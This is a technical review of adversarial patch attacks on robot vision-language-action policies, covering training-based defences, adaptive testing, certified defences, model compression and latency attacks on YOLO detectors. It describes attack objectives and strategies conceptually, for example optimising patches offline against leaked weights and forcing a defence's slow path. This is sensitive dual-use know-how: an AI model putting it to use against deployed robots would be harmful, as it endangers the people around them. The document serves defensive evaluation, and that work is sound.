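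A later paper from the laboratory adds to the uncertainty. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* reports a 56.8% failure rate on Long for its defence under an adaptive attack, or a 43.2% success rate. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* reports the same success rate for the same defence and attack, but says its patches target the original policy unless otherwise specified. If both figures come from the same experiment, one of the papers probably describes the attack wrongly.

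For the printed patches, the APFT paper mentions no new optimisation, and its caption to photographs of the trials describes the policies as facing "the same attack". The 94% retention on the real arm is therefore best read as a result under a fixed attack. The patches ranged from 5 to 20 cm square, but the paper gives no results by size, so the average could hide a weakness against the largest ones.

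### No extra delay, but no comparison either

Yin and Zhang claim that APFT adds no inference overhead. They did not measure latency, but the claim follows from the method, which changes only the values of the encoder's weights.

Their case against test-time defences is weaker, because they consider such defences too slow for closed-loop control but did not test any. Zhu and colleagues provide some of the missing measurements for OpenVLA on an RTX 4090, the same type of GPU Yin and Zhang used for their robot. A decision took 265 ms without a defence, about half RECLAIM's average.

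RECLAIM's average time does not reflect its long pauses: it took about 263 ms on ordinary steps, but about 5.9 seconds on every twentieth step, when it compared possible edits to the image.

RECLAIM also preserved less success than APFT. Under UADA, OpenVLA succeeded in 52.9% of attempts with RECLAIM, compared with 68.8% without a patch or a defence, so it retained 77% of its original success rate. The corresponding figure for APFT is 98%. The two experiments used different patches, placements and numbers of attempts, so the comparison is only rough.

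The joint-sensor check of Wang, Li and Xu comes much closer, with 94% retention for OpenVLA under UADA. It is therefore unclear whether APFT preserves more task success than the best run-time defence. Testing both with the same patches and starting positions could answer this.

### Evidence from other groups

The papers on attention-based training all come from one laboratory in Shenzhen. VASA closely resembles AGSD, the attack in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*. VASA adds the smoothness term, but each of the three undefended policies fails at the same rate under both attacks on every suite. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* cites the APFT paper but tests only the related defence. Five of its six success rates for that defence exactly match those in the earlier paper, so it offers little independent confirmation even of that defence.

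Other groups have tested parts of the underlying idea. Zhu and colleagues report that attention on the patch fell by 81% at the moments when RECLAIM edited the image, and the robot completed many more tasks. This fits the diagnosis, but the edits also remove the patch's pixels, which would help even if attention were not the cause. Zhu and colleagues also report that the gripper and the target object naturally attract attention. A defence that spread attention more evenly could therefore harm the policy. APFT avoids this by using the teacher's attention as its standard.

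When Horiba and colleagues suppressed a patch-related feature in SmolVLA, the second policy they tested, the gains were modest and clean performance still fell. Their method doesn't correct attention, so this result doesn't contradict Yin and Zhang.

The evidence justifies including an attention loss when retraining an encoder against patches, since EDPA-AF alone fails badly against VASA, but it is too weak to guarantee 94% retention. A developer who wants to rely on that figure should first test the hardened policy without a patch, and then against new patches that target its actions directly.

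## How much robustness remains when the attacker adapts or the task changes?

New patches are a particular problem for a training-only defence because the weights stay the same after deployment. An attacker who obtains the weights, from a public release or from the memory of a single robot, can optimise a patch offline without a time limit and then use it against every robot with the same weights. The defence doesn't detect attacks, so the patch keeps working until somebody notices the failures and the developer retrains the model.

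Keeping the weights secret helps only partly. Xu and colleagues made EDPA patches using only each policy's base model, before it was fine-tuned for LIBERO. The patches raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 25% to 75%, and π0's from 15% to 24%. The attacker doesn't need images of the robot's task either. Patches made on the Spatial suite caused OpenVLA to fail every attempt on the other three suites.

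None of those policies had a defence. If a developer hardens a public model and keeps the new weights secret, an attacker with the public model can make only fixed patches at first. But the attacker could harden a copy of the public model with the published method and optimise patches against that copy. Results under fixed attacks therefore overstate robustness, even for a secret model.

### What a sound adaptive test requires

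Yin and Zhang assume that an adaptive attacker has gradient access to the defended policy. A tester can easily simulate this for a training-only defence by running the usual attack again on the hardened model, with no purifier to compute gradients through. A sound test should still meet several conditions:

- The new patches get at least as many optimisation steps as the old ones, and start from several random patterns.
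- The tester tries several attack goals, including some that the defence did not train on, and also reuses the old patches.
- The attack covers everything the attacker could vary, such as the patch's size and position and which cameras see it.
- The robot carries out whole attempts, because a small error in the features or actions doesn't show whether the task will fail.
- The reported result is the lowest success rate across the attacks. The tester should measure it again in new attempts, since the lowest of many noisy results will be partly bad luck.

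The tester should also check that the attack works as expected. A larger patch or a longer optimisation should do at least as much damage as a smaller or shorter one, and a random noise patch shows how much harm comes from just covering part of the image. If the attack combines several goals, the tester should try different weights for them, as Wang and colleagues did with their joint-sensor check.

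### From fixed to adaptive patches

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* contains the clearest adaptive test of a training-only defence for VLA models. The researchers hardened OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA-AF, which trains the visual encoder to restore its usual features when an adversarial patch is present. They then optimised new EDPA patches against the hardened policy for 50,000 steps, as many as they had used against the original policy. They placed a separate patch in each of the policy's two camera views, main and wrist. Each success rate comes from 500 attempts.

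| Suite | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | EDPA-AF, fixed patches | Retention | EDPA-AF, adaptive patches | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97.2% | 22.2% | 96.2% | 99% | 85.4% | 88% |
| Long | 93.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% | 91% | 43.8% | 47% |

EDPA-AF is less effective against adaptive patches than against fixed ones, for which it seems to have nearly solved the problem. When the patches are adaptive, the failure rate on Goal rises from 3.8% to 14.6%, and on Long the robot fails more often than it succeeds. The recovery share falls from 99% to 84% on Goal and from 90% to 41% on Long.

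Task length explains only part of the difference between the suites. If a Long task were like two Goal tasks in a row, adaptive retention would be 0.88², or 77%. It would take about six in a row to bring retention down to Long's 47%. Perhaps the patches for Long exploit something specific to those scenes, or the robot recovers less well from the unusual positions caused by its early mistakes.

EDPA-AF lowered clean success by only 0.8 percentage points on Goal and 0.6 on Long. By the break-even formula, it is still worth using in this test if attackers target more than about 1% to 2% of attempts, even when they adapt.

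Attacking both cameras does much more damage than attacking one. On Long, the undefended policy succeeded in 68.4% of attempts with a fixed patch in the main view only, 48.2% with one in the wrist view only, and 10% with patches in both. If the two patches did their damage independently, success with both would be about 35%. One intact view evidently helps the policy compensate for the other, so a test that attacks a single camera can make a two-camera robot look much safer than it is.

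The adaptive figures are upper limits on the remaining robustness, because a better attack could lower them. The adaptive attack optimised the two patches separately, although an attacker could optimise them together. It also used only EDPA's objective, which EDPA-AF trains on. However, a single printed patch would rarely cover as much of both views as two digital ones do.

### Attacks with a different goal

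Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), the patch attack from *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, shows what can happen when the attacker chooses another goal. The attack looks for a patch that maximises

$$0.8\,\bar{a}_{\text{patch}}+0.2\,L_{\text{disp}}+0.5\,L_{\text{align}}.$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\text{patch}}$ is the average attention weight from the policy's action tokens to the patch's tiles in the last three attention layers. As in EDPA, the other two terms measure how much the patch disturbs the image's features and their match with the instruction.

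The attention term requires gradients through the language model, so an AGSD attacker needs more of the policy's weights than an EDPA attacker does.

The matching defence, Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning (SARF), is almost the same as APFT without the loss for changes over time. It uses as much training data as EDPA-AF.

The next table gives OpenVLA's success rates from *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*.

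| Suite | Defence | No attack | EDPA | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | 79.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal | EDPA-AF | 77.2% | 60.4% | 2.8% |
| Goal | SARF | 79.0% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| Long | None | 53.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Long | EDPA-AF | 51.0% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| Long | SARF | 53.4% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

On Goal, EDPA-AF retains 76% of the original success under EDPA but only 4% under AGSD, while SARF retains 94% and 92%. The AGSD patches that defeated EDPA-AF appear to have been fixed, since the earlier SARF paper mentions new patches only for its own defence. If so, an attacker can break EDPA-AF without access to the hardened weights by using an attack objective that EDPA-AF was not trained against.

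A likely reason is that EDPA-AF's loss weights all tiles equally, so errors in the few tiles that capture the attention may add little to the loss.

The comparison favours SARF in one respect, because SARF presumably trains on patches from AGSD, an attack from the same paper, whereas EDPA-AF does not. UADA and UPA, which target the robot's actions, better test whether SARF's protection extends to other attacks. Averaged over the four suites, SARF retained 95% of the original success under UADA and 96% under UPA. These results are encouraging, but *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* describes new patches only for AGSD and lists adaptive attacks by third parties as future work.

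EDPA-AF's 60.4% on Goal under EDPA is still 34 points above the 26.1% that Xu and colleagues found. If their patches were adaptive, that may explain only part of the gap, because adaptive patches cut OpenVLA-OFT's success on Goal by 11 points. Running the old and new patches against the same hardened OpenVLA would show how much of the gap adaptation explains.

### Moving a defence to another task

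Developers often fine-tune a separate policy for each set of tasks, and hardening each one takes time. EDPA-AF needed 50,000 training steps per policy. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* therefore proposes the Source-Norm Transferable Robustness Vector (SN-TRV), which reuses the weight changes from tasks that a developer has already hardened. It has four steps:

1. For each source task $i$, subtract the original encoder weights $\theta_i$ from the hardened weights $\theta_i^R$. The difference $\Delta_i=\theta_i^R-\theta_i$ is the defence update.
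2. Average the updates of all source tasks to get $\bar\Delta$.
3. Multiply $\bar\Delta$ by a factor $\lambda$ that makes it as long as the source updates are on average. Length here means the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes.
4. Add the result to the encoder of the new task's policy.

The third step is necessary because updates that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For two updates of lengths $r_1$ and $r_2$ with cosine similarity $c$, the factor is

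$$\lambda=\frac{r_1+r_2}{\sqrt{r_1^2+r_2^2+2r_1r_2c}}.$$

If the updates are equally long ($r_1=r_2=r$) and orthogonal ($c=0$), this becomes $2r/\sqrt{2r^2}=\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. For example, two orthogonal updates of length 10 have an average of length 7.07, and multiplying by 1.41 restores the length to 10. If both updates point in the same direction, nothing cancels and $\lambda$ is 1.

The source tasks were Spatial and Object. For OpenVLA-OFT, the updates from the two tasks were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.094. Their mean length was 10.60, but their average had a length of only 7.84, so it was scaled up by a factor of 1.352 to match. Each source update therefore enters the new encoder at about 68% of its full strength, instead of the 50% that plain averaging would give.

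The similarity of 0.094 between the updates is small but far above the value of about 0.00004 typical of two random directions among 600 million weights, so the updates have something in common. Some of that overlap may be unrelated to robustness, because both training runs started from related encoders and used similar images.

### How well the transferred defence works

The next table shows OpenVLA-OFT's success rates with both cameras under attack, on the two suites not used in the update. A dash marks a test the paper doesn't report.

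| Update added to the encoder | Goal, no attack | Goal, fixed | Goal, adaptive | Long, no attack | Long, fixed | Long, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial only | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Object only | 92.8% | 80.0% | – | 92.6% | 60.6% | – |
| Plain average | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
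| SN-TRV | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

Even one borrowed update raised success under fixed patches by 50 to 65 percentage points. Much of what the encoder learns from EDPA-AF is therefore not specific to the task. SN-TRV did much better than plain averaging, and its adaptive retention was 84% on Goal and 50% on Long. EDPA-AF trained on the task itself had 85.4% and 43.8% success, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

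The length of the update affects success, but the exact rule for choosing it may not matter. Under fixed patches on Goal, success was 91.8% with a factor of 1.25, 95.4% with 1.352 and 93.6% with 1.41. With a factor of 2, which amounts to adding both updates at full strength, success fell to 74.2% under attack and 86.4% without an attack.

The method also worked on two other policies under fixed EDPA patches. With OpenVLA, it came within about one percentage point of EDPA-AF on both suites, although clean success on Goal fell by 4.8 points. With π0, success under attack on Long rose from 32.8% to 71.4%, but clean success fell from 81.0% to 75.8%. By the break-even formula, the defence is worthwhile in that case only if attackers target more than about 12% of attempts.

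A transferred defence also inherits the weaknesses of its source. On OpenVLA's Goal suite, SN-TRV built from EDPA-AF updates reached 59.2% under EDPA but only 2.0% under AGSD. When built from SARF updates, it reached 72.4% under EDPA and 71.8% under AGSD. The source and target encoders must also share the same architecture and starting weights, so a developer cannot move an update from OpenVLA to π0.

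### Trials on a real arm

The EDPA-AF trials with π0 on the PiPER arm also tested transfer between tasks, using an update for each task built from two of the others. The table gives success rates, measured with printed EDPA patches in the scene except in the first column.

| Task | No patch, no defence | No defence | One borrowed update | SN-TRV | EDPA-AF on the task itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
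| Pick and place | 82% | 29% | 35% | 55% | 59% |
| Open a drawer | 70% | 22% | 28% | 47% | 50% |
| Stack a cube | 64% | 18% | 25% | 41% | 43% |
| Long task | 56% | 12% | 22% | 40% | 42% |
| Average | 68.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% | 45.8% | 48.5% |

SN-TRV raised average success under attack from 20.3% to 45.8%, which gives a retention of 67% and a recovery share of 53%. Without any adversarial training on the target task, it did almost as well as EDPA-AF. A single update borrowed from another task helped far less than it did in simulation. This may be because real tasks differ more from one another than LIBERO's suites do, so one task's update is less useful for another.

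Retention on the long task was 71%, slightly higher than on the others, so the collapse on LIBERO's Long suite does not appear here. But the patches were probably fixed, because the paper's default is to optimise them against the original policy, and an adaptive attacker might do considerably more damage. The paper gives no clean success rates for the defended policies on the arm.

### Fine-tuning after hardening

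A robot's owner may want to teach it a new task after the developer has hardened it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses clean images, so its loss doesn't penalise weight changes that undo the defence. It is still unknown how much robustness these defences would lose. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* adds the defence only after a policy has learned its task, and neither Xu and colleagues nor the SARF paper tests later fine-tuning.

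The transfer results suggest indirectly that a defence can tolerate some differences in the surrounding weights, since an update from Spatial still worked on an encoder that had been through different ordinary training. But making the update 26% shorter, by using the plain average instead of SN-TRV, lowered success under fixed patches by 19 points on Goal and 17 on Long. Later fine-tuning might cause a similar loss if it weakened the defence by a similar amount.

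A developer can avoid this risk to the encoder by freezing it and fine-tuning only the rest of the model. The features then stay as robust as before, although the language model may learn to depend more on the features that a patch can still distort. For SARF, the attention may also change, because the language model computes it. The developer can also fine-tune the original encoder and then add a stored defence update, as SN-TRV does. With either approach, the developer would have to test the finished policy against new patches, because the old results come from a model with different weights.

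### Guarantees against any patch

An adaptive test covers only the attacks someone has tried, whereas a certified defence covers every patch up to a chosen size. The main example for VLA models is CertVLA, Lu and colleagues' double-masking method, which has to run the policy many times per decision.

The number of times CertVLA has to run the policy per decision depends on the largest patch the guarantee should cover. Masks that are $M$ pixels wide and start $s$ pixels apart cover every patch up to $M-s+1$ pixels wide. For example, masks 75 pixels wide that start 38 pixels apart cover patches up to 38 pixels wide. An image 224 pixels wide then needs a 5-by-5 grid of masks and at least 27 runs per decision. To cover the 50-pixel patches that Xu and colleagues used, masks of the same width could start at most 26 pixels apart, which requires a 7-by-7 grid and at least 51 runs.

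The certificate lets the masked predictions differ by up to a tolerance, which depends on how much masks change the actions in clean attempts. An attempt counts as a certified success if the robot completes the task and every chunk passes. The table shows average success over the four LIBERO suites under patch attacks.

| Policy | Success with CertVLA | Certified success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
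| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |

Lu and colleagues set the tolerance so that roughly half of clean attempts should pass. But OpenVLA-OFT passed in at least 94% of attacked attempts, which suggests that the test attempts differed from those used to set the tolerance.

Certified training can provide a robustness guarantee without adding computation at run time, but it made the small network in Lechner and colleagues' laser-guided robot much less accurate. Extending it to camera images and a model with billions of weights would be far harder, so developers who harden a VLA model through training currently have to rely on adaptive tests.

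## Does trained-in robustness survive on real-time hardware?

A robot with an onboard computer may need a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one researchers hardened and tested. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images. A latency budget that limits a model's size should therefore also limit how robust training can make it.

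### Robustness and model size

The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, because these often only make gradients harder for attackers to use. Most entries are therefore training-only defences.

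The entries differ in training method as well as size, so the fairest comparison is between networks trained in the same way. The first three CIFAR-10 networks in the table share a method and learned from the same number of synthetic images. The next two also share a method, but the larger one learned from 50 million synthetic images and the smaller one from 20 million. The last two come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

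| Training method | Network | Parameters | Operations per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | PreActResNet-18 | about 11 million | – | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| Same | WideResNet-28-10 | about 37 million | 11 billion | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| Same | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 77 billion | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | WideResNet-28-10 | about 37 million | 11 billion | 92.4% | 67.3% |
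| Same | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 77 billion | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 23 billion | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 106 billion | 93.7% | 73.7% |

RobustBench doesn't list run times, so the operation counts are estimates. Bartoldson and colleagues found that adversarial training of WideResNets takes about 7,822 operations per parameter for each image, the equivalent of 27 forward passes. One forward pass therefore takes about 290 operations per parameter (7,822/27).

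With the first method, replacing the largest network with the smallest lowers robust accuracy by 7.6 percentage points but clean accuracy by only 1.4. The pattern on ImageNet is similar, though less extreme. The next table shows four sizes of one network design from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023). The parameter counts are for the standard versions, without the paper's small change to the first layers.

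| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 74.1% | 52.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 77.0% | 57.7% |

Robust accuracy falls by 8.2 points from the largest network to the smallest, while clean accuracy falls by 4.3 points. A developer who shrinks a model until it meets a real-time deadline, and checks only its clean accuracy, will therefore underestimate how much robustness it has lost.

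Size does not replace adversarial training. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 classifies 94.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under AutoAttack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average attack success rate across random noise, masks and natural changes to images falls by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, largely regardless of how a model was trained. Halving a model's size would then raise the rate by about 4 points. These changes are much weaker than an optimised attack, so the result does not show that size alone protects a model against one.

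Network design also affects robustness. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports 63.7% robust accuracy from networks with half as many parameters as comparable ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* reports that a small vision transformer improved on every measure tested when a short series of convolutions replaced the layer that cuts images into tiles. The change increased computation by 8.1%.

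### Training a smaller network for longer

More training can partly make up for a network's small size, and it adds no computation at run time. The 79-million-parameter network in the first table beats the 267-million-parameter one above it by almost a point and needs about 70% less computation per image. Bartoldson and colleagues gave both networks the same training budget, but for the smaller one they used more of it on new images and less on network size.

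They chose its size with a formula for the loss on test images, which combines a model's performance with and without an attack. They fitted the formula to the results of many training runs:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the best size for a given amount of training computation can reach the same loss with about 10% more computation. By the same formula, a network a quarter of the best size needs roughly twice the original amount.

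The formula also implies a limit on how far more data can make up for a smaller network. When the budget is divided in the best way, the first two terms are almost equal. Unlimited data would remove the second term, which would offset a doubling of the first but not much more. Shrinking the network to a fraction $\omega$ of its size multiplies the first term by $\omega^{-0.24}$, which passes 2 when $\omega$ is about one twentieth, or about 4 million parameters for the 79-million-parameter network. The real limit probably comes sooner, because Bartoldson and colleagues left small networks with large training sets out of the fit after finding that they did worse than predicted.

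These figures come from WideResNets and images 32 pixels wide, and the same exponents may not hold for a robot policy. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack also takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training. That is slightly less than the factor of eleven estimated earlier, because the attack steps need gradients only for the image, not the weights.

If the latency budget leaves time unused, RobustBench results suggest using it for a larger network before adding modules. Adding the MeanSparse operator to the WideResNet-94-16 seemed to raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%, but a stronger attack lowered the figure to 73.1%. MixedNUTS, which runs a second network alongside a robust one, reaches 95.2% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy of 69.7% is a point below that of a plain WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of synthetic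 images.

The visual encoder is the obvious part of a VLA model to enlarge. It accounts for only about 4 of the 27 ms that π0 takes to run on an RTX 4090, so doubling its size might add another 4 ms. The developer would then have to retrain the rest of the model to work with the new features.

### Compressing a robust network

Developers can also shrink a network after hardening it. Quantisation stores each weight, and sometimes each activation, with fewer bits. Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. Distillation, when used for compression, trains a small network to imitate a larger one.

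The simplest form of pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. But a weight that hardly affects clean images may still help the network resist an attack. Robustness-aware pruning therefore chooses which weights to remove by their effect on the loss under attack. HYDRA, a 2020 method of this kind on RobustBench, makes a useful example:

| Network | Pruned? | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
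|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, HYDRA | Yes | 89.0% | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* | No | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| PreActResNet-18, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | No | 87.4% | 58.5% |

The pruned network scores 0.7 points lower than the unpruned network of the same design on clean images and 2.4 points lower under attack. Their training may have differed in other ways, so pruning may not explain the whole gap. The third network was small from the start and is still slightly more robust than the pruned one, though it benefited from a newer training method. It is also easier to run quickly, because ordinary GPUs save little time on a pruned network's zero weights unless the zeros form a regular pattern.

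Another pruned network on the leaderboard, a ResNet-18 from 2021, did much worse. It scored 87.3% on clean images and 40.4% under attack, while an unpruned ResNet-18 from 2022 scored 85.7% and 52.5%. The training methods again differ, but the example still shows that a compressed network can be more accurate than a full one on clean images and less accurate under attack.

The leaderboard has less evidence on distillation. Low Temperature Distillation reached 57.7% robust accuracy and 86.0% clean accuracy with a WideResNet-34-20, while an earlier method without distillation reached 56.8% and 85.6% with the same design. Because the two networks are the same size, the comparison does not show whether a smaller student keeps its teacher's robustness.

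RobustBench also ranks networks by their accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as noise and fog, and compressed networks do very well on this test. One with binary weights scored 94.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 88.3% on damaged ones, compared with 94.8% and 73.5% for an ordinary, larger network. The test involves no attacker, so these scores are not evidence that binary weights preserve an adversarial defence.

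Quantisation could weaken a hardened VLA model because hardening changes each weight so little. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, the defence updates for OpenVLA-OFT had a mean length of 10.6, spread over roughly 600 million encoder weights. The typical change per weight was therefore $10.6/\sqrt{600{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.0004. Suppose the weights of a layer lie between −0.1 and 0.1:

- With 8 bits, there are 256 possible values, about 0.0008 apart. The typical rounding error is 0.0002, half the size of the defence's change.
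- With 4 bits, there are 16 possible values, about 0.013 apart. The typical rounding error is 0.004, about nine times the defence's change.

Rounding to 4 bits would not necessarily erase the defence. Rounding errors are close to random and partly cancel when a layer adds up thousands of products, whereas the changes from training reinforce each other. Still, the risk is a good reason to test the compressed policy again.

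The new test should use patches optimised against the compressed policy. If the quantisation also rounds activations, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a standard attack may fail for that reason alone. The tester can avoid this by computing gradients as if there were no rounding, then testing the resulting patch on the rounded model.

### Attacks that make a model slow

An attacker can also make a model miss its deadlines without changing its answers. These latency attacks work against many object detectors, the networks that draw boxes around objects such as cars and people in an image. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the attacks on three generations of YOLO, a family of fast detectors common on small computers.

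Such a detector first proposes many overlapping candidate boxes, each with a confidence score. A step called non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates:

1. Discard all boxes with a confidence below a threshold.
2. Keep the remaining box with the highest confidence.
3. Compare it with every other box, and delete those that overlap it too much.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the boxes that are left.

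In an ordinary photograph, few boxes survive step 1, so the remaining steps take almost no time. The attacker alters the pixels to raise the confidence of boxes that contain nothing. Thousands of these empty boxes may pass the threshold, and because they overlap little, each round deletes only a few. Beyond a certain point, the time grows with the square of the number of boxes, so ten times as many boxes take about a hundred times as long.

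A faster GPU helps less than expected. On the small Jetson computers that Wang and colleagues tested, the comparisons were the bottleneck, while on desktop GPUs it was data transfer between the GPU and the main processor. Even an A100 data-centre GPU fell below 30 frames a second under the two strongest attacks.

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack, SlowTrack, that raised the crash rate of a camera-based driving system to 95%.

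### Training a detector to ignore phantom objects

Wang and colleagues' defence, Underload, is a form of adversarial training that leaves the detector's architecture and the suppression step unchanged. It begins by working out how many boxes the hardware can handle. If $T$ is the time available per frame and $T_{\text{net}}$ the time the network takes, the number of boxes $C$ has to satisfy

$$aC^2+bC<T-T_{\text{net}},$$

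where $a$ depends on how fast the GPU compares boxes and $b$ on how fast it exchanges data with the main processor. The largest number of boxes is therefore

$$C_{\max}=\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+4a\,(T-T_{\text{net}})}}{2a}.$$

The paper prints this formula without the first $-b$ and with a minus sign under the root, which would often give no real solution. This may be a typo. When the squared term dominates, a GPU that compares boxes four times as fast can handle only twice as many boxes.

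The training then works as follows:

1. Start with an ordinarily trained detector.
2. For each training image, run a four-step gradient search for small pixel changes that raise the objectness loss, which measures how badly the detector distinguishes objects from empty areas.
3. Apply a mask that keeps these changes away from the real objects, so that they fall mainly on the background.
4. Train the detector to find the right objects in the altered image.
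5. After several passes through the data, count the boxes the detector produces under attack. If there are more than $C_{\max}$, shrink the mask so that the changes cover more of the image, and continue.

The search targets the objectness loss because this affects the detector in much the same way as a real latency attack. The detector's outputs in the two cases had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, compared with 0 to 0.2 for the classification loss. The training concentrates on the background because phantom objects appear there first and need smaller pixel changes there. Altering the real objects as well would make the detector worse at recognising them.

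The mask seems to work as intended on VOC, a set of everyday photographs. With YOLOv5s, Underload lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 15.6 and 17.4 for two earlier kinds of adversarial training, and was at least as accurate as both under all three attacks.

### Frame rates and the loss of accuracy

On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the defence raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second, cutting the time per frame from about 77 to 23 ms. Wang and colleagues also converted two detectors to TensorRT, software that speeds up a trained network on Nvidia hardware, and attacked them with the method from *Overload* (2023). The table gives the time per image.

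| Detector | Device | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 ms | 418.5 ms | 31.0 ms |
| YOLOv5s | Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 ms | 87.7 ms | 19.9 ms |
| YOLOv5s | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 6.3 ms | 28.6 ms | 6.3 ms |
| YOLOv8s | Jetson Xavier NX | 42.2 ms | 45.7 ms | 40.3 ms |
| YOLOv8s | Jetson Orin NX | 18.2 ms | 21.7 ms | 18.1 ms |

The attack slowed YOLOv5s on the Xavier to about two frames a second, but the hardened version ran at normal speed. The newer YOLOv8s barely slowed in this test, even without a defence. The protection against slowdown evidently survived conversion to TensorRT, but the weights stayed at full 32-bit precision, so the test doesn't show how quantisation would affect it.

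The accuracy results are less favourable. The next table gives mean average precision, a standard score for detectors that is higher when they find the right objects in the right places. COCO is another set of everyday photographs, and BDD contains driving images. The attack columns give the lowest score across three published attacks.

| Detector and images | Clean, no defence | Clean, Underload | Attack, no defence | Attack, Underload | Retention |
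|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, VOC | 73.3% | 68.9% | 4.5% | 50.3% | 69% |
| YOLOv5s, COCO | 51.3% | 43.6% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 65% |
| YOLOv5s, BDD | 50.7% | 34.6% | 4.7% | 25.1% | 50% |
| YOLOv8s, VOC | 82.5% | 72.6% | 6.8% | 66.1% | 80% |
| YOLOv8s, COCO | 57.7% | 45.7% | 10.9% | 42.0% | 73% |
| YOLOv8s, BDD | 53.4% | 39.3% | 2.6% | 33.2% | 62% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the 4.4-point loss of clean accuracy on VOC, but YOLOv5s lost 16.1 points, almost a third of its score, on the BDD driving images, where delay matters most. According to the break-even formula, the defence is worthwhile if attackers target more than about 9% of images on VOC, or more than 44% on BDD. The formula counts only accuracy, and both thresholds would be lower if it included the danger of a detector running at two frames a second.

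The mask also helped little on BDD, where one of the earlier methods had almost the same clean accuracy with YOLOv5s (34.0%). Cars and pedestrians are small in these images, so nearly everything is background and the mask protects very little.

The protection weakens as the attack gets stronger. Under the *Overload* attack, the hardened YOLOv5s scored 68.4% on VOC at an attack strength of 30 on the paper's scale, 59.3% at 50 and 53.3% at 70. All three attacks tested alter pixels directly, so the results don't show whether the defence would withstand a printed patch.

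A developer can instead limit how much work the suppression step may do. The simplest way is to cap the number of boxes, but a low cap may discard real objects in a crowd, and a high cap still lets many phantom boxes through. Some detectors, such as DETR, avoid the step. DETR always outputs a fixed number of boxes, and its run time hardly changed when Wang and colleagues gave it images with up to 100 objects. But they considered such designs too slow for small computers in 2024.

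Policies such as π0 have no suppression step. They divide every image into the same number of tiles and produce an action chunk of fixed length, so an altered image should have little effect on their run time. An altered image could still slow a robot that uses a separate detector, or one whose policy writes out a plan of varying length before it acts.

### Attacking a defence's run time

The same weakness probably affects run-time defences that do more work on some inputs than on others. The closest evidence is a 2020 paper by Hong, Kaya and colleagues, cited in *Overload*, on slowdown attacks against multi-exit networks. These networks save time by stopping early on easy images, so an attacker can try to make every image look hard. Applying this to defences is an inference, but the mechanism is much the same.

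An attacker can trigger PatchCleanser's slow second round just by making the labels disagree, which may be easier than making the defence output a wrong label. A patch could also set off the joint-sensor check's alarm, and so its slow masking step, on every frame, even if the patch would not have fooled the policy.

Average run times on clean images understate this risk. By the earlier estimates, the joint-sensor check has a false alarm rate of 1.7% and takes about 140 ms to respond, so the response adds an average of only 2.4 ms per clean frame. Under a patch that triggers the alarm every time, it adds the full 140 ms to each frame. A developer should compare the full delay with the latency budget and assume that it will occur on many frames in a row.

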